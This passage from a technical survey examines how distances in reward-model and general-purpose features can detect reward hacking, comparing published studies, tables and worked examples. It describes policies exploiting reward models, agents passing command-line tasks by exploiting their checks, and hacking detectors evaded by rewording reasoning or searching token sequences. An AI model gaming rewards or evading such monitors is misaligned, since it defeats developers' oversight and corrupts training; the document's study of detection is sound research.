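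The choice of reward model mattered more than the penalty. With Llama 2 and no penalty for either model, InfoRM won 58.5% of helpfulness comparisons against an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%. On harmlessness prompts, it won 63.6% and lost 7.6%. The penalty also helped less when training contained fewer harmlessness prompts. With two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, InfoRM with the penalty won 28.5% of harmlessness comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 19.8%.

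These results support the penalty, but they don't show how much the choice of features mattered. Testing that would require computing the same penalty from an ordinary reward model's features, which Miao and colleagues did not try because they consider the method applicable only to InfoRM's space. Counting outliers after training doesn't test it either, since a policy trained to keep a distance small will have few outliers by that distance. The win rates are more independent evidence, but GPT-4 both judged the comparisons and labelled the hacks, so an exploit that GPT-4 preferred would have counted as a win.

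Two assumptions also weaken the theoretical case for the penalty. Miao and colleagues derive it from the same kind of confidence bound as AdvPO. That bound requires a linear reward head, but InfoRM uses a small nonlinear network. They also assume that the two responses in a comparison are independent, although both answer the same prompt. If the prompt accounts for 80% of a feature's variance, the difference between the two responses has only a fifth of the variance that the derivation assumes. The uncertainty about that feature's weight is then about 2.2 times as large as the penalty implies. This may do little harm for features that describe the topic, because responses to the same prompt share them.

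### Compressed and ordinary features compared

The most direct comparison of features comes from Miao and colleagues, who plotted the same kinds of responses in InfoRM's space and in an ordinary reward model's. The outliers in InfoRM's space were hacked responses, while responses in the ordinary space were more scattered and many outliers were not hacked. They conclude that hacked responses stand out only in InfoRM's compressed space.

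AdvPO found that distance in an ordinary reward model's features rose almost in step with the reward error. This seems to conflict with the result above, but the two experiments measured different things. Yu and colleagues also used an ordinary reward model, and their best-of-$n$ experiments measured something different again.

| | Zhang and colleagues (AdvPO) | Miao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
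|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Last-layer embedding | 128 or 256 compressed features | Hidden layer |
| Reference set | Preference data | Starting policy's responses | Sampled answers to training problems |
| Outlier score | Distance from zero, scaled by the data in each direction | Mahalanobis distance from the mean | Error of a network that predicts the features |
| What it had to match | Average gap between proxy and gold scores at each training step | GPT-4's label for each response | Correctness of the selected answer |

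How well an outlier score works depends most on whether it has to track the average error over a training run or pick out individual hacked responses. A score can do the first very well and still be poor at the second. Suppose hacked responses have distances that are on average only 0.3 standard deviations larger than those of normal ones. The AUROC for individual responses is then 58%, not much better than guessing. But if the hacked share rises evenly from 0% to 100% over 11 checkpoints, with 1,000 responses measured at each, the correlation between the average distance and the hacked share is about 0.95, because averaging over each checkpoint's responses reduces the random variation to about 0.03 standard deviations.

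AdvPO's correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are therefore consistent with a plot where many outliers are harmless. An ordinary embedding may mix a weak sign of hacking with much other variation that averages out over many responses but not in a single one.

Differences between the reference sets could also explain some of the disagreement. A response that the starting policy would rarely write may still resemble many responses in the preference data. It would be an outlier relative to InfoRM's reference set but have a small distance from AdvPO's. That small distance would be appropriate if the preference comparisons had taught the reward model to judge such a response.

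The plots may also not be a fair test of ordinary features. A two-dimensional plot can't show thousands of features faithfully. Miao and colleagues drew their other plots with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances. Even in InfoRM's own space, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses. The ordinary space could contain a similar separation that appears only after scaling by the covariance. Miao and colleagues give no AUROC or FAR95 for either space.

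Some of InfoRM's separation may also come from using a second model, one that the hacking policies hadn't been trained against. InfoRM eliminated visible hacking on helpfulness prompts, so the hacked responses to those prompts presumably came from policies that had learned to exploit an ordinary reward model's features. Using a second model can't fully explain why the penalty worked, because the penalised policies did train against InfoRM's own distance.

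### Ordinary features in best-of-$n$ sampling

Yu and colleagues provide evidence that ordinary features can also help with individual responses. They tested whether the choice of features mattered for their outlier score by replacing the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialised network. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics with 512 candidates. Selection by reward alone was 71.2% accurate.

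| Weight on the outlier score | Reward-model features | Random-network features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 (no reward) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The reward model's features were better than the random network's at every weight. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the patterns that the reward model has learned for its task. However, the result shows only that learned features are better than random ones. It does not show that preference training improved them, because the same language model might have done as well before that training.

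The outlier score also worked on unfamiliar topics. Yu and colleagues trained the prediction network only on the grade-school problems and then applied it to BIG-Bench Hard. With 512 candidates, accuracy was 1.7% for the reward alone, 11.0% for the reward with the penalty and 22.1% for the outlier score alone. Best-of-$n$ sampling compares answers to the same prompt, so novelty that all the answers share, such as that of an unfamiliar topic, doesn't change their order. It could affect a training method that compares responses across prompts.

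Two examples suggest that the score may have detected unusual format rather than wrong arithmetic. In the first, a wordy solution to a problem about laundry gave 50 pounds instead of 100 and lacked the required answer line. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In the second, a short, correct solution to a problem about rodents included the answer line and rose from 976th to first. If the penalty did respond to format, a wrong solution with a proper answer line could have escaped it. Unusual format was useful evidence here because it often accompanied wrong answers, but a policy in training could learn to fix the format without fixing the errors.

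The size of the prediction network used to measure novelty also affected the result. Larger networks reproduced the features more accurately, with an error of 0.127 compared with 0.24 to 0.28 for smaller ones. But their final accuracy was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues think the larger networks also predicted unfamiliar features well, which made unfamiliar responses look ordinary.

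### Generic and preference-tuned embeddings

*RewardUQ* made the comparison that Yu and colleagues left out, though for a different purpose. It started from two families of language models with the same architecture. Qwen3 is a family of general-purpose models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 was made by training Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 26 million preference pairs.

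Two of the methods it tested keep the language model frozen and read its embeddings. One is the Bayesian linear head described earlier, and the other trains 20 small networks on the same embedding and measures their disagreement. Two other methods also train the language model. Each method was trained on one of three preference datasets, with between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and then tested on RewardBench.

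The study gives every response an interval of plausible rewards and counts a choice as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. Let $a$ be accuracy, $t$ the share of pairs on which the model is confident and right, and $f$ the share on which it is confident and wrong. The overall score is

$$\frac{t}{a+0.2(1-a)} - \frac{f}{(1-a)+0.2a}$$

For a model with $a = 0.8$, $t = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$, this is $0.60 - 0.14 = 0.46$. Doubling the confident errors lowers it to 0.32.

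Both frozen-embedding methods scored much higher with Skywork embeddings than with generic ones. With generic embeddings, they did worse than the methods that train the language model. In the appendix's breakdown of the score, Skywork embeddings consistently gave higher accuracy and more choices that were both confident and right. The difference was especially large for the Bayesian linear head, which had the best score in most settings.

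Calibration was usually acceptable with either family of features. In the appendix, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was typically below 0.10, and the average amount by which the actual probability fell outside the predicted limits was typically below 0.04. This second error rose sharply in one case, the set of 20 small networks on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

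These results are weaker evidence for using reward-model features to measure novelty than they first appear. *RewardUQ* always computed the reward and its uncertainty from the same embedding. A generic embedding can therefore score poorly because a small head can't learn preferences well from it, even if it is excellent at detecting strange text. The Skywork models had also been trained on about 400 times as many comparisons as the smallest of the three datasets contained, so much of their advantage may come from better knowledge of preferences. *RewardUQ* didn't test the case of a developer who already has an accurate reward model and only wants a distance from a general-purpose encoder.

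No policy searched for exploits in that study. In the experiments that did involve hacking, Miao and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model, and Yu and colleagues compared a reward model with a random network. None of the three studies measured the same hacked responses using both a reward model's features and a general-purpose encoder's.

### Reward errors or generated video?

Research on video generation shows another difficulty in interpreting a clear separation. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-video model against a reward model that scores a video from the generator's internal representation of it, called a latent, without needing to produce the pictures. The reward model learned from preferences between videos. It pools features from the eighth block of the generator's network and converts them to a score between 0 and 1.

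Without any restraint, the score approached 0.95 within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. In a slower run, the generator also kept training on real videos, which held it closer to them:

| Training step | Average score, real videos | Average score, generated videos | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
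| 500 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

The measures of motion and image quality come from VBench, a standard test of video generators, and higher is better. The reward model's score for generated videos rose while both measures fell, so it was increasingly overrating them.

Su and colleagues then plotted the reward model's features for real videos and for videos generated after optimization against a fixed reward. The two groups hardly overlapped, and only 1.3% of nearest neighbours came from the other group. Real videos lay along a path from low to high scores, and generated videos lay beyond its high end, where the reward model had received no supervision.

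The generated videos already outscored real ones by 0.115 before any optimization, almost half of the final gap of 0.241, so the reward model may have responded to traces that any generated video carries. Distance from real videos therefore may not measure reward error. Su and colleagues do not give the share of cross-group neighbours for the generator before optimization, so we can't tell how much of the separation came from hacking. If the groups were already far apart, a detector could have recognised nearly every generated video without identifying which ones the reward model overrated.

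Videos from the generator before optimization would be a better reference set, just as Miao and colleagues used the starting policy's responses. Differences between real and generated videos would then mostly cancel, and the remaining distance would reflect what optimization had changed. Since a change may not be an error, a further test would check whether, among videos generated at the same training step, the most distant were also the most overrated. Su and colleagues report averages for each step, which can't be used to check this.

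The generated videos lay beyond the familiar high scores, as the response with excessive detail did in the earlier example. A very unusual reward requires unusual features, at least with a linear head, so distance in reward-model features should be good at finding this kind of exploit. The experiment provides less evidence about exploits with ordinary scores and ordinary features.

Their remedy, CORE, keeps retraining the reward model's final layers on the generator's latest output. Su and colleagues recognise that a network trained only to prefer real videos to generated ones could learn to recognise generated video instead of judging quality. For each prompt, they therefore use a preferred real video, a less preferred real video and a generated one, with scores $\ell_+$, $\ell_-$ and $\ell_g$, and minimise

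$$-\log\sigma(\ell_+-\ell_g) - 0.5\,\log\sigma(\ell_+-\ell_-)$$

Both videos in the second term are real, so the reward model can't reduce that term by recognising generated video. With CORE, generated and real videos overlapped in the reward model's features and received similar scores. The generator's total VBench score rose from 83.96 before optimization to 84.92 after it. CORE also trains the generator to match the features of real videos, which explains part of the overlap, but the result still shows that generated videos need not form a separate group.

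Su and colleagues also tested features from different depths of the generator's network:

| Measure | Block 4 | Block 8 | Block 12 | Block 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates before motion collapsed | 420 | 850 | 510 | 290 |
| Accuracy on preferences | 68.2% | 76.4% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| Correlation of score with image quality | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The block that predicted preferences best also withstood optimization longest, although block 16 was more accurate than block 4 and failed sooner. This experiment used the features to compute the reward rather than a distance, but it still suggests that the deepest available features are not necessarily the safest. Most of the distances discussed so far use the last layer.

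### Distances trained on known hacks

A developer who has labelled examples of hacking can also train the features so that distance reflects whether a response is hacked. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) did this in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* with a network of only 14 million parameters. The network reads the full record of an AI agent's work on a command-line task, including its written reasoning, its commands and their output. The agent solved the task honestly in some records and passed by exploiting the automatic check in others.

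Each record has three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent received the reward, whether it hacked, and whether its instructions had told it to hack. Training places records farther apart the more of these labels differ. A simple classifier then reads the resulting features and predicts whether the agent hacked. On tasks absent from training, its results were:

| Text available to the network | AUROC | FAR95 |
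|---|---|---|
| Full record | 94.7% | 17.0% |
| Reasoning removed only at test time | 62.1% | 91.5% |
| Reasoning removed in training and testing | 76.3% | 77.3% |

With the full record, the detector performed about as well as a large language model that judged the records directly, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Most of the detector's success depended on what the agents wrote about their actions. When a language model reworded the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral terms, the detector missed 7 of them.

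This is a supervised detector of hacking, not a measure of novelty, because the hacking label was one of its training targets. Its results don't show that an untrained distance would find the same hacks, or that this trained one would find new kinds of hack. Belenky and colleagues didn't train an agent against the detector, but they did search for short token sequences that would fool it. In one sequence they found, replacing a single token changed the predicted probability of hacking from 0.3% to 87.7%. An agent that could search for such changes in the other direction might learn to lower its predicted probability of hacking without hacking any less.

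## Can the two kinds of features be combined, and how should the result be tested?

General-purpose features keep properties that preference training can discard, and reward-model features leave out some variation that doesn't affect the score, so it makes sense to measure novelty in both. Chen and colleagues did this for text classifiers with a score called GNOME. GNOME improved detection on average, but it still ranks a harmless change above a harmful one when we apply it to the three example responses.

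### Averaging two distances

GNOME starts from the squared Mahalanobis distance in the pretrained network, $D_{\text{pre}}^2$, and the one in the fine-tuned network, $D_{\text{ft}}^2$. The two can have very different scales, and a plain sum would mostly follow whichever varies more. Chen and colleagues therefore standardise each distance before averaging:

$$G = \frac12\left(\frac{D_{\text{pre}}^2 - m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{D_{\text{ft}}^2 - m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

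The means $m$ and standard deviations $s$ come from familiar texts held out of training. On the eight pairs of datasets described earlier, FAR95 was:

| Outlier score | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift | All eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in pretrained features | 29.9 | 70.7 | 50.3 |
| Distance in fine-tuned features | 81.0 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 | 36.5 |

GNOME did worse than the better of the two single distances on seven of the eight pairs, but its user does not need to know which kind of shift to expect. It can also beat both distances when the two kinds of shift occur together. With short film reviews as the familiar texts and texts from other tasks as outliers, FAR95 was 26.0% for GNOME, 35.8% for the pretrained features and 48.8% for the fine-tuned ones.

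Chen and colleagues also varied how they combined the distances. The last column gives the average for outliers from other tasks, where both kinds of shift occur.

| Combination | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift | Both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised, mean | 36.9 | 36.1 | 13.0 |
| Standardised, larger of the two | 38.3 | 37.9 | 14.0 |
| Not standardised, mean | 44.0 | 33.3 | 20.5 |
| Not standardised, larger of the two | 45.3 | 33.9 | 24.8 |

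The mean was slightly better than the maximum, and standardising mattered more than the choice between them. Joining or averaging the two feature vectors instead raised FAR95 on semantic shift by about 20 points. The weights are equal because tuning them would require examples of the outliers.

GNOME needs one extra pass through the pretrained network. For a reward model, the natural choice for this second network is the language model it started from.

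### The three responses again

In the earlier example, the three-feature space represented a general-purpose encoder, and the amount of detail, $u$, represented the reward model's features. Over the reference set, the squared distance has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$ in the three-feature space, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ in $u$ alone. For the rhyming couplets, the standardised squared distances are $(64-3)/2.45 \approx 24.9$ and $(0-1)/1.41 \approx -0.7$, which average 12.1.

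| Response | Reward error | General features | Reward-model features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rhyming couplets | 0 | 24.9 | −0.7 | 12.1 |
| B, invented citations | 6 | 15.1 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| C, excessive detail | 4 | 13.5 | 24.7 | 19.1 |

The average correctly gives C a large distance, but it ranks the harmless couplets (A) as more novel than the invented citations (B). Used as a penalty, it leaves A with $-12.1\gamma$ and B with $2 - 8.6\gamma$, so B scores higher for every positive $\gamma$. Taking the larger distance has the same fault. Taking the smaller one ranks A as the least novel, but B then gets only 2.1, its distance in the reward model's features.

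Unequal weights aren't a general solution. B outranks A if the general features have less than 22% of the weight. But if the couplets' style feature were 20 instead of 8, that limit would fall to 2%, where the general features would be nearly useless for detecting invented citations.

The averaging fails because A and B are both far out in the general features and close to ordinary in the reward model's features, which omit the property that makes each one unusual. They differ in whether that property matters to people, and neither distance measures this. The preference data could have supplied the information, but in this example the reward model learned nothing about either property from them.

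Subtracting one distance from the other doesn't help either. The general distance exceeds the reward-model distance by 25.6 for A and 13.0 for B, so a penalty on this difference would be largest for A, the couplets.

### Sending disagreements to a judge

Although disagreement can't tell A from B, it can show where a closer look is worthwhile. If we call a response "far" when fewer than 1% of reference responses are at least as far out, there are four cases:

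| General features | Reward-model features | What the response may be |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | Familiar, or an exploit that neither distance detects |
| Far | Near | A harmless change such as rhyme, or a harmful one that the reward model's features omit |
| Far | Far | A response like C, with extreme values of something the reward model represents |
| Near | Far | A change that the reward model's features emphasise and that other variation hides in the encoder |

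A penalty has to treat every response in the second row alike, but a person or a second judge can read each one and decide whether it is an exploit. Suppose a batch of 10,000 responses contains 200 exploits, and the second row holds 500 responses, 100 of them exploits. A judge who reads those 500 can find up to 100 exploits, whereas 500 responses chosen at random would contain about 10.

Xu and colleagues tested this kind of routing using the uncertainty of a single distance-aware reward model. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, compared with 87.5% for the same number of random pairs. Sending 42.5% of pairs raised accuracy to 91.6%, close to the 92.3% DeepSeek-R1 reached alone. In the chat category, routing reached 98.3%, higher than the reward model alone (95.8%) or DeepSeek-R1 alone (95.5%).

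The uncertain pairs also took the judge longer, which suggests they were harder. Routing the 9.2% took 245 seconds in total, compared with 208 for random pairs. It was still a better use of time, because random routing needed 361 seconds to reach 88.2%.

Xu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to limited training data from uncertainty due to people's disagreement about which response is better. They send comparisons to a judge based only on the first kind, because a judge can't do much about a comparison on which people would split evenly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that routing on a simpler signal, a small gap between scores, captured only 5% of the best possible gain, because a small gap can also mean that the prompt is difficult. Asking the judge for a confidence interval and routing on its width captured 26%. Random routing was a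 strong baseline, so a disagreement score should have to beat it at equal cost.

None of these experiments used disagreement between general-purpose and reward-model features to decide what to send to a judge. Routing also relies on the judge to catch the reward model's errors. A language model that can't look up sources may accept invented citations as readily as the reward model did, and a policy in training could learn to exploit that.

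### Choosing what to label

Besides correcting individual scores, the verdicts can be used to update the reference set and the preference data. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain responses to human annotators and adding the results to the preference data. If annotators confirm that the reward model scores couplets correctly, developers can add couplets to the reference set. If annotators find invented citations, training on the new comparisons can help the reward model learn to represent citation accuracy.

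Choosing which examples to label is known as active learning. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, combined two signals for this purpose. Their method, BAL-PM, picks the comparison that maximises

$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\,H(x)$$

where $U$ is the preference model's uncertainty about the two responses and $H$ measures how much the prompt adds to the variety of those already chosen.

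Several small networks take the features of a frozen language model as input, and each predicts the probability that people prefer the first response. $U$ is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two networks predict 90% and 10%, $U$ is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. If both predict 50%, $U$ is zero. $U$ therefore favors comparisons on which the networks' predictions differ over ones they all predict to be close. This matters because annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of such comparisons.

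The novelty term uses the frozen model's embedding of the prompt:

$$H(x) = \log D(x) - \frac{1}{m}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance to the prompt's 13th nearest neighbour, $n(x)$ is the number of chosen prompts within that neighbour's distance, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly logarithmically. The first chosen prompt nearby lowers $H$ by $1/m$. In theory, $m$ is the number of features, but with 4,096 features the reduction would be only 0.0002. Melo and colleagues treated $m$ as adjustable and set it to 1.

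BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same prediction quality on summaries of Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news summaries from outside the training data. Selecting by uncertainty alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit posts. It chose many comparisons that shared a prompt, so only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Removing either the uncertainty term or the novelty term made BAL-PM worse. The novelty term had the most influence early on, and its influence faded as the chosen prompts covered more of the available ones.

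This success doesn't carry over directly to a penalty. BAL-PM measures the novelty of prompts, not responses, and both of its terms start from the same frozen features. It also uses novelty to choose what to label, so a false alarm wastes one label, whereas in policy training it would discourage a good response. Melo and colleagues note that even in active learning, nonsensical prompts could be chosen for labeling if the language model spreads them widely through its feature space.

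### Keeping general features inside the reward model

Instead of consulting a second network, developers can try to make the reward model retain more of what it learned before preference training. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the language model's original output layer alongside the reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimises

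$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

$L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the version that worked most reliably, $L_{\text{text}}$ falls as the language-model layer gives the chosen response a higher probability, so the hidden states must remain useful for generating text.

With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy was:

| Training | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
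|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features with a new head | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary preference training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| With the text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain comparisons from outside the training data. The text-generation loss helped most on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Frozen features did worst everywhere, so general features alone were a poor basis for the reward, though they improved it when combined with preference training.

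The method also reduced overoptimization. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 405 candidates, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained this way reached an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary one. In reinforcement learning, gold scores began to fall early for policies trained on the ordinary reward models but kept rising for policies trained with the new method.

Yang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the reward, but not distances in the regularised features. Those features would plausibly expose more exploits. For example, knowing which authors wrote which papers helps a network predict the text of a genuine citation. But like distance-preserving training, the method may also keep harmless differences such as rhyme. And when Chen and colleagues tried to preserve general features in classifiers, they recovered only part of what fine-tuning removed.

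Earlier layers of the reward model are another possible source of general features. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) measured outlier scores at every layer of fine-tuned classifiers, on about 180 pairs of datasets. The last layer was rarely the best, and the best layer depended on the type of outlier. The method therefore collects the scores from all layers into a list and uses a second detector to judge whether the whole list is unusual. These were the average AUROCs:

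| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Mean over layers | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92 | 74 | 94 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest training text | 92 | 93 | 99 |

For Mahalanobis distance, the second detector was an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest. For cosine similarity, it was a rank-based measure of centrality. Simple averaging made results considerably worse with Mahalanobis distance, so GNOME's success with two averaged scores doesn't mean that averaging more of them is safe. The paper warns that the method can reject inputs that the classifier handles well.

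### Testing against reward error

A detector used for a reward penalty should be tested on whether it finds the responses that the reward model overrates. All of these combinations can look successful if they are tested on detecting novelty instead. To isolate the effect of the features, the reward model, reference set and distance formula should stay fixed. The test would compare the base language model's features, the reward model's features, a combination of both, and the random-network features that Yu and colleagues used as a control.

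The test needs a measure of true quality for each response, such as an answer key, careful human judgement or a gold reward model. A gold model is the cheapest, but it may make the same errors as the proxy. Zhang and colleagues checked their uncertainty estimate using averages over each training step, which isn't enough here because a penalty acts on individual responses. The test should also distinguish overrated responses from underrated ones, since only overrated responses should lose reward.

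We can count the results by adapting *RewardUQ*'s confident and unconfident choices, replacing "confident" with "not flagged" and "unconfident" with "flagged". False alarms are flagged responses that the reward model scored accurately, and misses are overrated responses that the detector did not flag.

Suppose a test set has 200 ordinary responses, 100 harmless rewrites and 100 exploits, half with excessive detail and half with invented citations. Each detector's threshold flags 5% of the ordinary responses. The counts below are invented for illustration:

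| Responses flagged | General features | Reward-model features | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, of 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless rewrites, of 100 | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Excessive detail, of 50 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Invented citations, of 50 | 40 | 2 | 32 |
| **False alarms** | 100 of 300 (33%) | 20 of 300 (7%) | 80 of 300 (27%) |
| **Misses** | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

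A test of novelty would count the rewrites and exploits together as outliers. The general features would then rank first, detecting 85%, and the reward model's features last, detecting 30%. If the test is for reward error instead, the general features are never the best choice here, because the combination has as few misses and fewer false alarms. Compared with the reward model's features, the combination prevents 30 misses but adds 60 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm.

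That comparison assumes an even mix of exploits. If a policy learned to produce only invented citations, the miss rate would be 96% for the reward model's features, 36% for the combination and 20% for the general features. A single miss rate can be misleading, so the test should report a separate rate for each type of exploit.

### Matched responses and held-out exploits

The harmless rewrites and the exploits should start from the same prompts and, where possible, the same original responses. Otherwise a detector could succeed by recognising the topic. Developers also have to confirm that the reward model under test still scores each rewrite accurately, since a change that is harmless for one reward model can mislead another. The exploits should come from policies trained against the reward model, with handmade examples added for types those policies did not discover.

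Tests should control for length because it often changes when a policy starts to exploit a reward model. If the exploits average 400 words and the rewrites 200, any detector that responds to length will look good. Developers can match the two groups for length and include a detector that uses only word count. If a more elaborate detector does no better than word count before matching and fails after it, it was probably measuring length. Exploits that consist of padding should be a separate group, since matching for length would remove what makes them harmful.

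Developers should hold out some types of exploit when choosing layers, weights and thresholds. *IR3* (2026) lists several types, including wordy answers that seem accurate, agreement that seems helpful, and code that passes its tests without doing the task. A developer could tune a combination of features on the first two and test it on the third. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups exploits by source: flaws in the reward model or automatic checker, hints left in the training data, and tasks with so few possible answers that guessing works. Holding out a whole source is a stricter test than holding out one kind of wordiness. The paper also highlights exploits hidden behind a plausible chain of reasoning, which are harder to detect from the text.

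The number of examples limits what the test can establish. If a detector misses 10 of 50 exploits, its estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Even if it misses none, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%, and optimization can find exploits far rarer than that.

### Repeating the test after training

Testing on a fixed set of exploits can't show how a policy will respond to the penalty. Developers need to train new policies against each penalised reward, tuning the strength $\gamma$ separately for each set of features. They then need to collect fresh responses from these policies and count the false alarms and misses again. Several training runs are necessary because policies may find different exploits in different runs.

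Success at this stage has to be judged by an independent measure of quality rather than by the detector's own alarm rate. A policy can keep that rate low either by avoiding exploits or by moving to exploits with ordinary features, so the low rate throughout the penalised runs of Miao and colleagues could reflect either.

The comparison should also include the reward without a penalty, a KL penalty and, for best-of-$n$ sampling, the outlier score without the reward. Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the selected answers, including on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that the network behind their outlier score had not been trained on. With 512 candidates, accuracy was 8.5% for the reward alone, 10.1% for the reward with the penalty and 11.9% for the outlier score alone. The last result shows that the reward model was making the selection worse, whereas the first two alone would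 have made the penalty look like a success.
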